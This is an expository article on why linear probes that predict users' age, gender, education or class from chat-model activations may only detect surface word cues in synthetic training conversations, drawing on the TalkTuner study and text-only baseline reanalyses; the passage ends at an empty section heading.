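# Validity problems in probing language models for user attributes

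## What a user-attribute probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations to find out what information they carry. Activations are the numbers the network computes between input and output. The method comes from computational linguistics, where researchers began in the mid-2010s to train classifiers on word vectors and hidden states to predict grammatical properties such as tense or part of speech. Probing was common by 2021, when Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* reviewed its weaknesses at length.

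A user-attribute probe takes the activations that a chat model computes while processing a conversation and predicts the user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They took the probes' high accuracy as evidence that the model has a "user model", an internal representation of the person it is talking to.

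Suppose a user writes, "Can you help me plan a retirement party for about forty guests?", and an age probe outputs "older adult". The probe may have detected the word "retirement", the topic, the age of the guest of honour (who may not be the user), or something the model has inferred about the user. The output would be the same in all four cases.

### From a conversation to vectors

Before a chat model can answer, software lays out the whole conversation as one string, with markers to show whose turn begins where, and cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it through a series of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds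 the result back in, so that the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have contributed so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of the layer's two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's stream to another's. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next one.

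*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention at each token reads only from that token and the ones before it. In the party request, the vector at "help" cannot reflect the retirement, which is mentioned later. The vector at the question mark can, but only after some layers of processing. Before the first layer, it encodes only the question mark and possibly its position.

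### Training the probe

A conversation of 500 tokens in a model with 40 layers yields 20,000 vectors. The researcher picks one token and one layer, runs many labelled conversations through the model and saves the vector at that spot for each. Chen and colleagues divide age into four classes: child (under 13), adolescent (13 to 17), adult (18 to 64) and older adult (over 64). For each class they fit a logistic probe,

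$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot h}}$$

where $h$ is the saved vector, 5,120 numbers long in this model, and $\theta$ is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 2 gives 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.50 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the output is high for conversations labelled "older adult" and low for all the rest, hence the name "one-versus-rest". Four classes need four weight vectors, and the class with the highest output becomes the prediction.

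If a probe outputs 0.88 for "older adult", that number is the probe's own estimate, fitted to the labels in its training data. It does not measure the language model's confidence. Because the probe adds up small contributions, the word "retirement", a formal register and a mention of grandchildren could each raise the score, and the output does not show which of them did.

Researchers test a probe on conversations held out of training. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained on 80% of their conversations and tested on the other 20%. This can reveal whether a probe has memorised individual conversations, but not whether it relies on a pattern that runs through the whole dataset, such as older users planning retirement parties in both the training and held-out conversations.

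Most of this work uses linear probes because a more flexible classifier can learn the task by itself, so its score may reflect the classifier rather than the language model. Belinkov describes a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. They train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract its score on those labels from its score on the real ones. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones.

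The choice of layer also affects the result. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate probe at every layer and reported the best validation accuracy, which slightly inflates the result. They also observed that accuracy generally rose with depth and took this to suggest that the probe was "not simply picking up information from the raw conversation text". The rise is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they applied their probes to the last token's vector. At the bottom of the network, that vector contains nothing from the earlier conversation, so accuracy has to start near chance and rise as attention brings information in. It would rise in the same way if attention brought in only the word "retirement".

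Chen and colleagues used two token positions. Their "reading" probe uses the vector after a sentence they append to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is". Their "control" probe, named for its use in steering the model, uses the vector at the last token of the user's own message. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated wording, instead averages the vectors over tokens. Probes built in these ways measure different things, so accuracies from different positions are not directly comparable.

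### Scores and chance levels

Four measures recur in the literature:

- **Accuracy** is the share of conversations that the probe classifies correctly.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the share it gets right within each class, averaged over the classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.
- **Macro F1** starts from two quantities for each class: precision (of the conversations the probe called "older adult", how many were) and recall (of the older adults, how many it found). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 averages it over the classes.
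- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a higher output to a randomly drawn member of a class than to a randomly drawn non-member. With more than two classes, researchers usually average it over the one-versus-rest probes.

A classifier that ignores its input gets the following scores when all classes are the same size.

| Measure | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
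|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Macro F1, guessing at random | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Macro F1, always naming one class | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When classes are equally common, an accuracy of 0.60 is poor for gender with two classes, where random guessing scores 0.50, but respectable for age with four, where it scores 0.25. When classes are unequal, always guessing the most common class scores that class's share. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tested a probe for the favourite genre (romance, crime or action) of 1,500 readers. Of these, 795 preferred romance, so always guessing romance scores 0.530. The probe's accuracy was 0.449, which is above one in three but below that baseline. It did beat a control with shuffled labels, which scored 0.406, so it had probably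 found something, though too little to be useful.

Accuracy can also be misleading when probes are trained one-versus-rest. With four classes of equal size, an "older adult" probe that always outputs "no" is right 75% of the time.

Even a probe score far above chance may reflect only simple features of the text, because chance is what a classifier achieves with no input. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe score "has no fixed meaning" until someone states what those features already predict. For the conversations that Chen and colleagues used, word and character counts predict user attributes nearly as well as the probes do.

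### Four claims that one score has to carry

Researchers use a high score to support claims of quite different strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. The text contains a cue to the attribute.
2. The model's activations carry that cue in linear form, so that a weighted sum can recover it.
3. The model holds a representation of the user that stays the same across different cues.
4. The model uses that representation when it answers.

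A held-out score well above chance alone shows only that the activations contain linearly decodable information that predicts the label on conversations like those tested. Because the activations are computed only from the text, the text must contain a cue to the label. If the text includes a system prompt that names the attribute, that cue may not come from the user.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a model's contextual word vectors contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. The argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a signal can add information about its source. By this reasoning, the claim that the activations contain the user's age adds little to the claim that the conversation contains it. A linear probe additionally shows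 that the information is in a form that a simple readout can extract.

The presence of information in a model's representations also does not imply that the information is useful for the model's task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that linguistic properties can be present even when the main task does not require them. In the experiments, as Belinkov describes them, the researchers built training sets in which every example had the same value of a property, so learning it could not help, but probes could still predict the property afterwards. Similarly, continuing a conversation about a retirement party requires a language model to keep track of the retirement, but may not require the user's age.

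Chen and colleagues make several of these claims. When they report the accuracies, they describe a "strong linear correlation" between user demographics and internal representations, which the scores support. In the abstract, they go further and describe a user model. They support this stronger reading with steering experiments, which are a different kind of evidence and need their own assessment.

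### What would tell the explanations apart

If the training conversations came from older users who talked about retirement, a probe would score well on them whether it detected the word "retirement", the topic, the guest of honour's age or the user's age. Only conversations in which these features vary separately can show which one the probe detects. The table gives the output that each explanation predicts for some altered messages.

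| Message | Word "retirement" | Retirement as topic | Age of another person | Age of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Help me plan a retirement party." | older adult | older adult | older adult | unclear |
| "I'm 24. Help me plan my grandfather's retirement party." | older adult | older adult | older adult | adult |
| "I'm 24. Help me plan a send-off for my grandfather, who stops working in June." | no signal | older adult | older adult | adult |
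| "I'm 24. Help me plan a retirement party for our goalkeeper, who is 38." | older adult | older adult | adult | adult |
| "I'm 70. Help me fix this spreadsheet formula." | no signal | no signal | no signal | older adult |

The first row has "unclear" under the user because people seldom organise their own retirement parties. Their colleagues and children do, and most of them are under 65. "Adult" might therefore be a good guess for the user, and "older adult" could describe the retiree correctly but not the user.

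The test in the last row is not decisive either, because a probe could pass it by detecting the phrase "I'm 70". To show that the model represents the user, the same probe would have to give similar outputs for a stated age, a first job in 1975 and a school reunion, without being trained on each type of cue.

Probes for other properties have failed this sort of test. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes probes that seemed to detect whether a language model takes a statement to be true. They were originally trained on statements without negations, and what they had found matched truth on that data but not elsewhere. When the testers added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

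Philosophers of cognitive science require more than correlation before they call an internal state a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their requirements into three criteria for a pattern of activations: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. To see why the third criterion matters, suppose a 35-year-old user mentions an older party guest and the probe outputs "older adult". If the activations represent the user's age, the model is wrong about the user. If they represent the guest's age, the model has made no mistake and the researcher has mislabeled the probe. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Even so,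 a researcher who cannot tell which of these two errors has occurred does not yet know what the probe measures.

### Dashboards and bias audits

Chen and colleagues built their probes to drive a panel beside the chat window. The panel shows the top prediction for each attribute, with a percentage, and lets the user change it. Ten of the 19 people who tried it linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the panel described them correctly. One man found that the panel listed him as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The panel was wrong about his gender but apparently right about what was shaping the answers, which is what a dashboard is meant to show. The 35-year-old organising a retirement party might be in a different position. If "older adult" reflects only the topic, the label implies that the system has misjudged her age when it may have inferred nothing about her. She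 may then see ageism in advice that anyone organising a retirement party would have received.

Suppose an auditor finds that conversations a probe marks "older adult" receive shorter or more cautious answers. The difference could be age bias, or people who ask about pensions and parties may need different answers from people who ask about homework. A probe can also decode an attribute that has no effect on the model's answers. In *It's How You Ask*, a probe could recover the gender of the name at the end of a message with a peak accuracy of 0.717, but the names had no effect on the models' outputs. The gender-associated wording of the message did affect them. An audit that stopped at the first probe would have wrongly flagged the name.

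## Probes trained on synthetic conversations

To train a user-attribute probe, researchers need conversations from people whose age, gender and education they know, but chat logs rarely include that information. *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) notes the lack of datasets in which such attributes come up naturally in dialogue between people and models. In June 2024, Chen and colleagues worked around this shortage by having language models invent the users, and many later studies have also trained their probes on invented users.

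### The TalkTuner data

Chen and colleagues needed the conversations for their dashboard, TalkTuner. They instructed two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, to role-play a user with a given attribute. For a woman, for example, the instruction included the line "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender", and the researchers labeled the resulting conversation "female". They later gave the conversation, without the instruction, to Llama-2-Chat-13B, the model they probed.

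Each attribute has its own set of conversations. Garg, who reanalysed the released data, counts between 2,900 and 4,500 per attribute. Chen and colleagues held back 20% of these for validation, or about 580 to 900 per attribute. With that many test cases, an accuracy of 0.96 has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way, so a gap of one or two points between attributes is weak evidence of a real difference.

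| Attribute | Classes | Chance, if classes are equal | GPT-4's agreement with the label | Reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 0.25 | 88% | 0.98 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.50 | 93% | 0.94 |
| Education | 3 | 0.33 | could not tell unless stated | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 0.33 | 95% | 0.97 |

The control probes, which omit the added sentence about the user, scored between 0.91 and 0.96. All of these results are far above chance, but how to interpret them depends on where the labels came from.

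### What the label records

The labels in the TalkTuner data record what Chen and colleagues told the generator model to write. Unlike age labels in a survey, they don't describe real people. A label stays the same even if the model follows the instruction badly. If GPT-3.5 had answered the request for an older user with a generic chat about spreadsheet formulas, the conversation would still be labelled "older adult". A caricature of an older person would get the same label, and a probe that recognised the caricature would be scored as correct.

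A generator instructed to make the user's age show is likely to produce a caricature. A real 70-year-old who wants help with a spreadsheet may give no hint of her age in ten messages, but the generator has to include one. The most readily available hints are associations it learned in training, such as pensions and grandchildren for the old and homework for the young. The data therefore contain few conversations in which the user's age never comes up, which would be the hardest to classify.

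Bayes' theorem shows how much this can matter. A probe that fits its training data perfectly estimates

$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid a)\,P(a)}{\sum_{b} P(x \mid b)\,P(b)}$$

where $x$ is the text and $a$ is one of the attribute's classes. In synthetic data, $P(x \mid a)$ is how often the generator writes $x$ when told to play $a$, and $P(a)$ is the share of such conversations that the researchers ordered. A dashboard for real users needs both quantities to come from real users.

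In a hypothetical example, the generator mentions retirement in 60% of its "older adult" conversations and in 1% of the conversations for each of the other three age classes, and all four classes are the same size. A mention of retirement then makes "older adult" about 95% probable. If older adults are 10% of a chatbot's real users and mention retirement in 2% of their conversations, while everyone else mentions it in 0.5%, the same mention makes "older adult" only 31% probable. A probe trained on the synthetic set would still output a probability near 95%, and its validation score would not reveal the error, because the validation conversations came from the same generator.

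A reasonable defence of the method is that Chen and colleagues wanted to know how the chatbot represents its user. If the chatbot associates pensions with old age, a conversation full of pensions should activate its "older adult" representation. On this view, the stereotypes are the object of study, and it hardly matters whether real pensioners fit them. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth, since the belief may be false.

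But this defence does not justify the label. If the target is the belief of the model under study, the label should record that belief. Instead it records the instruction given to the generator, which for the GPT-3.5 conversations was a different model. Holmov and colleagues therefore ask the model under study multiple-choice questions about the user of each conversation, average its answers over several orderings of the options, and train probes to predict those answers. A model's answer to a direct question may not match what it relies on when nobody asks, but this label at least concerns the right model.

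### Using GPT-4 to check the role-play

Chen and colleagues checked the synthetic conversations by having GPT-4 classify the user's attribute from each one. Its classifications matched the labels for 88% of the age conversations, 93% of the gender conversations and 95% of the socioeconomic status conversations.

The check was worth making because a low figure would have revealed that the role-play had failed or left no trace in the text. The high figures show that the generators usually followed the instruction and left a cue that another model could detect, but they cannot show that people in these groups write this way. GPT-4 learned its associations from much the same kind of text as GPT-3.5, so it would recognise GPT-3.5's stereotype of a rich person whether or not rich people fit it.

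GPT-4 also checked the data for topic diversity and hidden correlations. But a dataset can cover hundreds of topics and still be confounded, if gardening comes up only with older users and video games only with adolescents. The topics need to be equally common in each class. Checking this requires counting across thousands of conversations, which a language model's judgement does not replace. Garg did this counting and found that words and characters alone predicted the labels about as well as the probes did.

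The reading probe predicted the dataset's education labels correctly 96% of the time, even though GPT-4 could not determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it.

A probe trained on synthetic conversations may detect an artefact of how they were generated. When a language model is prompted to write as a user with little schooling, its output may contain patterns that no reader would connect with education, such as a stock opening or a particular message length. A probe trained on thousands of these examples can learn such a pattern even if it has nothing to do with how people with little schooling write.

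The other, less troubling explanation is that the probe had learned from labelled examples where the generators drew the line between high-school and college-educated users, while GPT-4 had to infer it. GPT-4 may have detected the differences between the two groups without knowing which label the generators would attach to them. The age results fit this explanation, since the probe also beat GPT-4 there, by 0.98 to 0.88, even though age cues are visible in the text.

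Garg's word counts cannot show whether the probe uses an artefact or a genuine cue, because a classifier trained on word counts also learns from labelled examples and would benefit from either. Two other experiments could distinguish them. If GPT-4 matched the probe after seeing a few dozen labelled conversations, the cues would be ones that a competent reader can use. If a probe trained only on GPT-3.5's conversations failed on Llama-2-Chat's, it would have learned one generator's habits. The published probes were trained on conversations from both models pooled together, so their scores do not show whether this happens.

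Chen and colleagues first included non-binary users as a gender class, but dropped the class after scrutinising their own work. The poster for *What Kind of User Are You* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, attributes the decision to "numerous problems" in the generated data and the classifiers, including a conflation of non-binary identity with sexual orientation. Removing the class was sensible, but the problems should also lower confidence in the classes that stayed. The researchers noticed this error because the generators misrepresented non-binary people in a way that an attentive reader can see. A more familiar misrepresentation of working-class or older users would be easier to miss, and GPT-4's agreement with it would be treated as evidence that it was accurate.

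Human review of synthetic conversations helps a little. *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* used GPT-4o to simulate users with assigned ages, occupations, nationalities and levels of education. All of them sought career advice, so the broad topic could not reveal their attributes. Human raters and a model judge assessed 50 of the dialogues. But the human raters could only judge whether a dialogue seemed right to them, and people share many of the stereotypes that models learn.

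In the wider field, studies commonly give little justification for their synthetic users. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that gave language models invented personas, either to play or to respond to. Only 22 (35%) explicitly discussed whether the personas were representative. In 38 (60%), the interaction was wholly constructed and unlikely to resemble the way people use chatbots, and 27 (43%) specified no population narrower than the general public. The review covers papers from leading conferences between January 2023 and April 2025 with "persona" in the title or abstract, and leaves out preprints and workshop papers. It would therefore miss many probing studies, and its percentages describe a neighbouring literature whose practices probing researchers have largely adopted.

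### Users who state their attributes

Some of these difficulties disappear if the user says who they are. Two members of Chen's team, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), ran a small test of this kind before anyone had built a training set on that principle. In slides for an October 2024 talk, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, they asked whether their probe for socioeconomic status captured something about users or only about their words. They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated the comparison for a list of brands that began with Kia. If the probe detects only words for expensive things, it should respond similarly to both sentences. If it detects a representation of the user, the car owned by George's friend should have little effect. Viégas and Wattenberg took the results as support for a user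 model. They also tried "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car", which is harder to score because a father's car is some evidence of his child's circumstances.

The car test tests one kind of cue after training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, built the contrast between the user and other people into the training data. They wrote 2,500 prompts in which a user states a gender (male or female), a race (Black or White) and a class (rich or poor), and someone else differs from the user. One reads, "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." They added 500 factual questions and small programming tasks that disclose nothing about the user, and translated a quarter of all the prompts into ten languages.

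Like Chen and colleagues, they fitted logistic probes to the activations at the last token. They scored the probes by fivefold cross-validation, so each prompt was tested with a probe that had not been trained on it. At the best layer, the average AUROC over the three attributes was 0.995 for Magistral 24B, 0.999 for Qwen3 14B, 0.990 for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.921 for the much smaller OLMo2-1B.

This design removes several confounds that the TalkTuner data leave in place:

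- The prompts cover the eight combinations of gender, race and class evenly, so a probe for class gains nothing by detecting gender. Chen and colleagues labelled each conversation for one attribute only. If their generators tended to make wealthy users male, their probe for wealth could have scored partly on gender.
- The user mentions an attribute outright, and nobody has asked a generator to make it show. There is no stereotyped topic for the probe to latch on to.
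- The word "rich" occurs in the example above although the user is poor. To classify the prompt by its content, the probe needs activations that keep track of whom the word describes.

The probes also remained accurate on prompts written to confuse them, such as "I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy", and on conversations that ran for five or more turns after the disclosure. These results are good evidence that the models keep a stated attribute linked to the person who stated it, which the TalkTuner scores do not establish.

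Distractors can also reveal the answer, however. If the other person always differs from the user, "my neighbor is rich" implies that the user is poor, and a probe could get the right answer by reading the neighbour's class and reversing it. One of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's validation prompts breaks this pattern by having a single father who can barely make rent describe how a poor woman paid for his son's school lunches. A set in which the neighbour matches the user half the time would remove the shortcut. A distractor about class also doesn't stop a probe from relying on explicit words for gender and race. In the example, the words "woman" and "White" are enough to get both right.

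Cross-validation does not guard against familiar wording either, unless all prompts from one template stay in the same fold. Otherwise the probe is tested on sentence frames that were in its training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested prompts that imply gender through a family role, such as "as a husband", and the probes still worked, but "husband" is close in meaning to "man".

The largest limitation of this design is that a user who writes "I'm poor" leaves nothing to infer. A near-perfect probe shows that the model has understood a sentence and kept the result in a form that a linear classifier can read, which one would expect of any competent chat model. The claim that language models form a model of the user is about people who never say such things. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also applied the same probes to names, occupations and tastes, which is a far more informative test than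 the training scores. They acknowledge that their prompts are synthetic and that the results may not carry over to ordinary users.

### Newer models, similar data

Several groups have since repeated the basic finding. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, the follow-up to the TalkTuner paper, Chen, Wu and colleagues report linear directions for the same four attributes in several open-weight chatbots. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Llama-2-Chat. These replications do not address the doubts about synthetic users, because another model given similarly stereotyped text will encode the same stereotyped cues.

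In an informal replication described in the online post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a researcher trained age probes for Llama-3.2-3B on 600 of the TalkTuner conversations. Some of the probes reached 95% accuracy. The message "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" activated the "child" probe, and a request for fun things to do during retirement activated the "older adult" probe. Through further tests, the researcher traced these responses to the age-specific nouns. A probe that detected the model's representation of the user would respond to these messages in the same way as one that detected only vocabulary. As future work, the researcher proposes testing contradictory prompts that combine nouns from different age groups.

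An experiment in the same post is more telling. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 96 dialogues in which one user hands over to another mid-conversation. In half of them the first user announces the change, and in the rest the new user just starts typing. The probe's prediction switched almost at once after an announcement and within about two turns without one. In the printed example of an unannounced change, the conversation goes from a teddy bear to a memo about project deadlines, so the probe could have been responding to the topic. In the announced example, a child says that his mother is taking over, and she keeps asking about dinosaurs. If the probe switches to "adult" there, it is responding to the change of speaker rather than the topic. A larger set of handovers with a constant topic would be an easy and useful test.

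The post also reports that Llama-3.2-3B, when asked directly for the user's age group, answered "child" for most conversations regardless of their label. This may be position bias, since "child" was the first option listed and small models tend to favour options because of their position. It could also mean that the model cannot express its own representation of the user's age in words. The test needs to be repeated with the options shuffled to distinguish between these explanations.

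Holmov and colleagues come closest to measuring how well a high score on constructed data predicts performance on natural conversations. They followed the approach of *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of stereotypes in personalisation that simulates users with scripted introductions. For each value of 13 attributes, they wrote explicit cues and placed them before 100 everyday tasks, producing 15,000 prompts. Because the same tasks recur with different cues, the label cannot be inferred from the task. Probes trained on these prompts reached a macro F1 between 0.98 and 0.99 on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. On natural conversations, which lacked the planted cues, the same probes scored between 0.39 and 0.43.

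Some of that collapse may be due to a change in labels rather than the missing cues. The labels for the constructed prompts were the planted attributes, while those for the natural conversations were the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained on the natural conversations with those answers as labels scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on them, so the conversations do contain a signal that probes can detect.

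## How much the words alone predict

In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Garg checked the TalkTuner probes with a method that needs no language model. Garg trained ordinary text classifiers on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released and measured how well the classifiers recovered the same labels. Anyone can repeat this check, because it uses only the published conversations and labels.

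Each conversation becomes a list of numbers. Some count single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and others count runs of two to four characters, which capture word endings, punctuation and spelling. A standard weighting called TF-IDF shrinks the counts of items that appear in most conversations, so "grandchildren" matters much more than "the". Garg held out 20% of the conversations for testing and tried several kinds of classifier on the rest. A linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum as a probe does, performed best for every attribute.

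| Attribute | Text-only baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four reading probes fall inside the baseline's interval, and all four control probes score below the baseline.

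The probe and baseline scores in the gender row may come from different test sets. Chen and colleagues list 2,400 gender conversations and tested on 480 of them, while Garg counts at least 2,900 conversations for every attribute in the released data.

### Where the cues are

Chen and colleagues had the generator write both sides of each conversation from one instruction. The assistant's replies could therefore reveal the label, for instance by recommending a retirement community to a user who had said nothing about retirement. To test this, Garg retrained the classifiers on the user's turns alone. Garg also separated the conversations by the model that wrote them. The released data include no education conversations from Llama-2-Chat.

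| Training and test data for the text-only classifier | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both generators, whole conversation | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Both generators, user's turns only | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5 only | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2-Chat only | 0.93 | 0.77 | – | 0.97 |
| Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat | 0.88 | 0.76 | – | 0.90 |

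Removing the assistant's replies changes almost nothing, so the invented user's own words are enough to predict the label.

The values in the last row are lower, at 0.76 to 0.90. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the generating model's style. That is plausible for age and socioeconomic status. When tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations, a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations does five points worse for age and seven points worse for socioeconomic status than one trained on Llama-2-Chat's own. For gender the difference is only one point. Llama-2-Chat's gender conversations are hard to classify whichever model's conversations the classifier was trained on, probably because they contain weaker gender cues. The 0.77 is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.82.

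If the extra conversations in the release came mostly from Llama-2-Chat, the baseline had a harder test than the gender probe. The baseline scored 0.95 on GPT-3.5's conversations alone, slightly above the probe's 0.94.

### Headroom

Garg calls the text-only baseline the "floor" and the best score that the full input allows the "ceiling". The gap between them is the headroom, and only there can a probe show that the language model adds something to the words. The normalised score

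$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers. It is 0 when the probe only matches the baseline and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. Garg cannot estimate the ceiling for the TalkTuner data and sets it to 1. For the gender reading probe, that gives

$$U = \frac{0.94 - 0.92}{1 - 0.92} = \frac{0.02}{0.08} = 0.25$$

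Garg reports 0.27, calculated from unrounded figures. The probe seems to have recovered about a quarter of what the words alone left unexplained.

But the difference of 0.02 amounts to about ten conversations out of 480. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.94 on 480 conversations is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{480}} \approx 0.011$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.96. At the lower end $U$ is roughly 0, and at the upper end it is roughly 0.5. The baseline is uncertain too. With the probe fixed at 0.94, a baseline of 0.89 gives a $U$ of 0.45 and a baseline of 0.94 gives 0. If the true ceiling were 0.96, because some of the invented users never revealed their gender, the original figures would give 0.5.

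$U$ is unreliable here because it divides by the headroom, which is small. With a headroom of 0.08, one percentage point of probe accuracy moves $U$ by 0.125. For age, the headroom is 0.02, and one point moves $U$ by 0.5. The control probe for education scored four points below the baseline and has a $U$ of −1.17, which means very little. Garg recognises this problem and relies on the raw accuracies for the user attributes.

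Treating an estimated baseline as exact can also produce a false discovery. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) probed language models for signs that they had trained on benchmark questions, and used a baseline to correct for surface differences between texts. One comparison gave a p-value of 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence. The p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the baseline.

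The normalised score is more useful where the headroom is large. Garg also reanalysed probes that predict a place's coordinates from Llama-2's activations at its name. For places around the world, the spelling of the name alone gives an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.61, since many names reveal their country. The probe on the largest model reaches 0.91, a gain of 77% of the headroom. For places in New York City, spelling gives 0.33 and the same model's probe gives 0.36, a difference within the baseline's margin of error. The reanalysis therefore supports the claim that the model contains a map of the world but undercuts the claim that it contains one of New York City, both of which the same researchers had made using the same kind of probe.

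### What the comparison leaves open

Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. The simple features may already determine the answer, so the baseline reaches the ceiling, or the full input may reveal so little that the ceiling is no higher than the baseline. The TalkTuner conversations are close to the first case. The second occurs when a real 70-year-old asks only about a spreadsheet formula, because the question gives neither a word counter nor a language model any evidence of the user's age.

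To test whether a probe detects more than word patterns, researchers need messages that reveal the writer's age only to a reader with the right knowledge. For example, someone who writes "I started school the year of the Suez crisis" is now about 75, because the crisis was in 1956. A word counter whose training data never mentioned Suez has no basis for guessing that age.

A probe can do worse on new data because the ceiling is lower, even if the model's representation hasn't broken down. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, a task for which the baseline and the ceiling can be calculated exactly. On noisier studies, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the headroom that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Similarly, a user-attribute probe may do poorly on real conversations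 because people reveal less about themselves in them.

So the TalkTuner accuracies neither establish nor refute a user model. Even if Llama-2-Chat did form a detailed picture of its user, a probe for that picture would have almost no room to beat a baseline of 0.98 on these conversations. The model must also infer age from words, so any representation of age should agree with the words, and matching the baseline is therefore no evidence against a user model.

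The defender could also point out that the word counter learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the language model formed its representations without any of these labels. Training the probe and the word counter on small datasets would test whether this matters. If the model already has a direction for "older adult", a probe should find it from a few dozen labelled conversations, too few for a word counter to learn most of the relevant vocabulary.

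### Why accuracy rises with depth

Chen and colleagues cited the rise in accuracy with layer depth as evidence that their probes were not relying only on the raw text, but accuracy at the last token has to start near chance. This is clearest for the reading probe, whose last token is always the "is" of "I think the age of this user is". Before the first layer, that token contributes the same word vector in every conversation.

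Suppose the first attention layer does nothing more than average the vectors of all the words so far. If $e(v)$ is the vector for word $v$, $c_v$ is the number of times the word occurs and $n$ is the length of the conversation, a probe with weights $\theta$ then computes

$$\theta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(w_i) = \sum_{v} \frac{c_v}{n}\,\bigl(\theta \cdot e(v)\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is a word-count classifier that gives each word the weight $\theta \cdot e(v)$. Accuracy would jump from chance to roughly Garg's baseline even though the model had only pooled the words. Real attention is uneven, and later layers combine words into phrases, so accuracy would rise more gradually and could keep rising for many layers. It would also rise if the model were building a representation of its user, so the rise does not favour either explanation.

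Braun found that probes in real models detect surface differences between texts more accurately at some layers than at others. In the Pythia family of open models, accuracy varied by up to 29.1 percentage points across layers. Accuracy can rise or fall with depth. In one of Braun's simulations, each layer added noise to a signal present in the original words, and accuracy fell from 0.75 at the bottom layer to 0.66 at the top.

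A fairer test of depth would compare each layer with the average of the initial word vectors over the whole conversation. Braun includes this average among the baselines because it contains nothing the model has computed. If a probe on this average scored close to 0.98 for age, the deeper layers could add little. Garg's results make a high score likely.

### Random labels and untrained models

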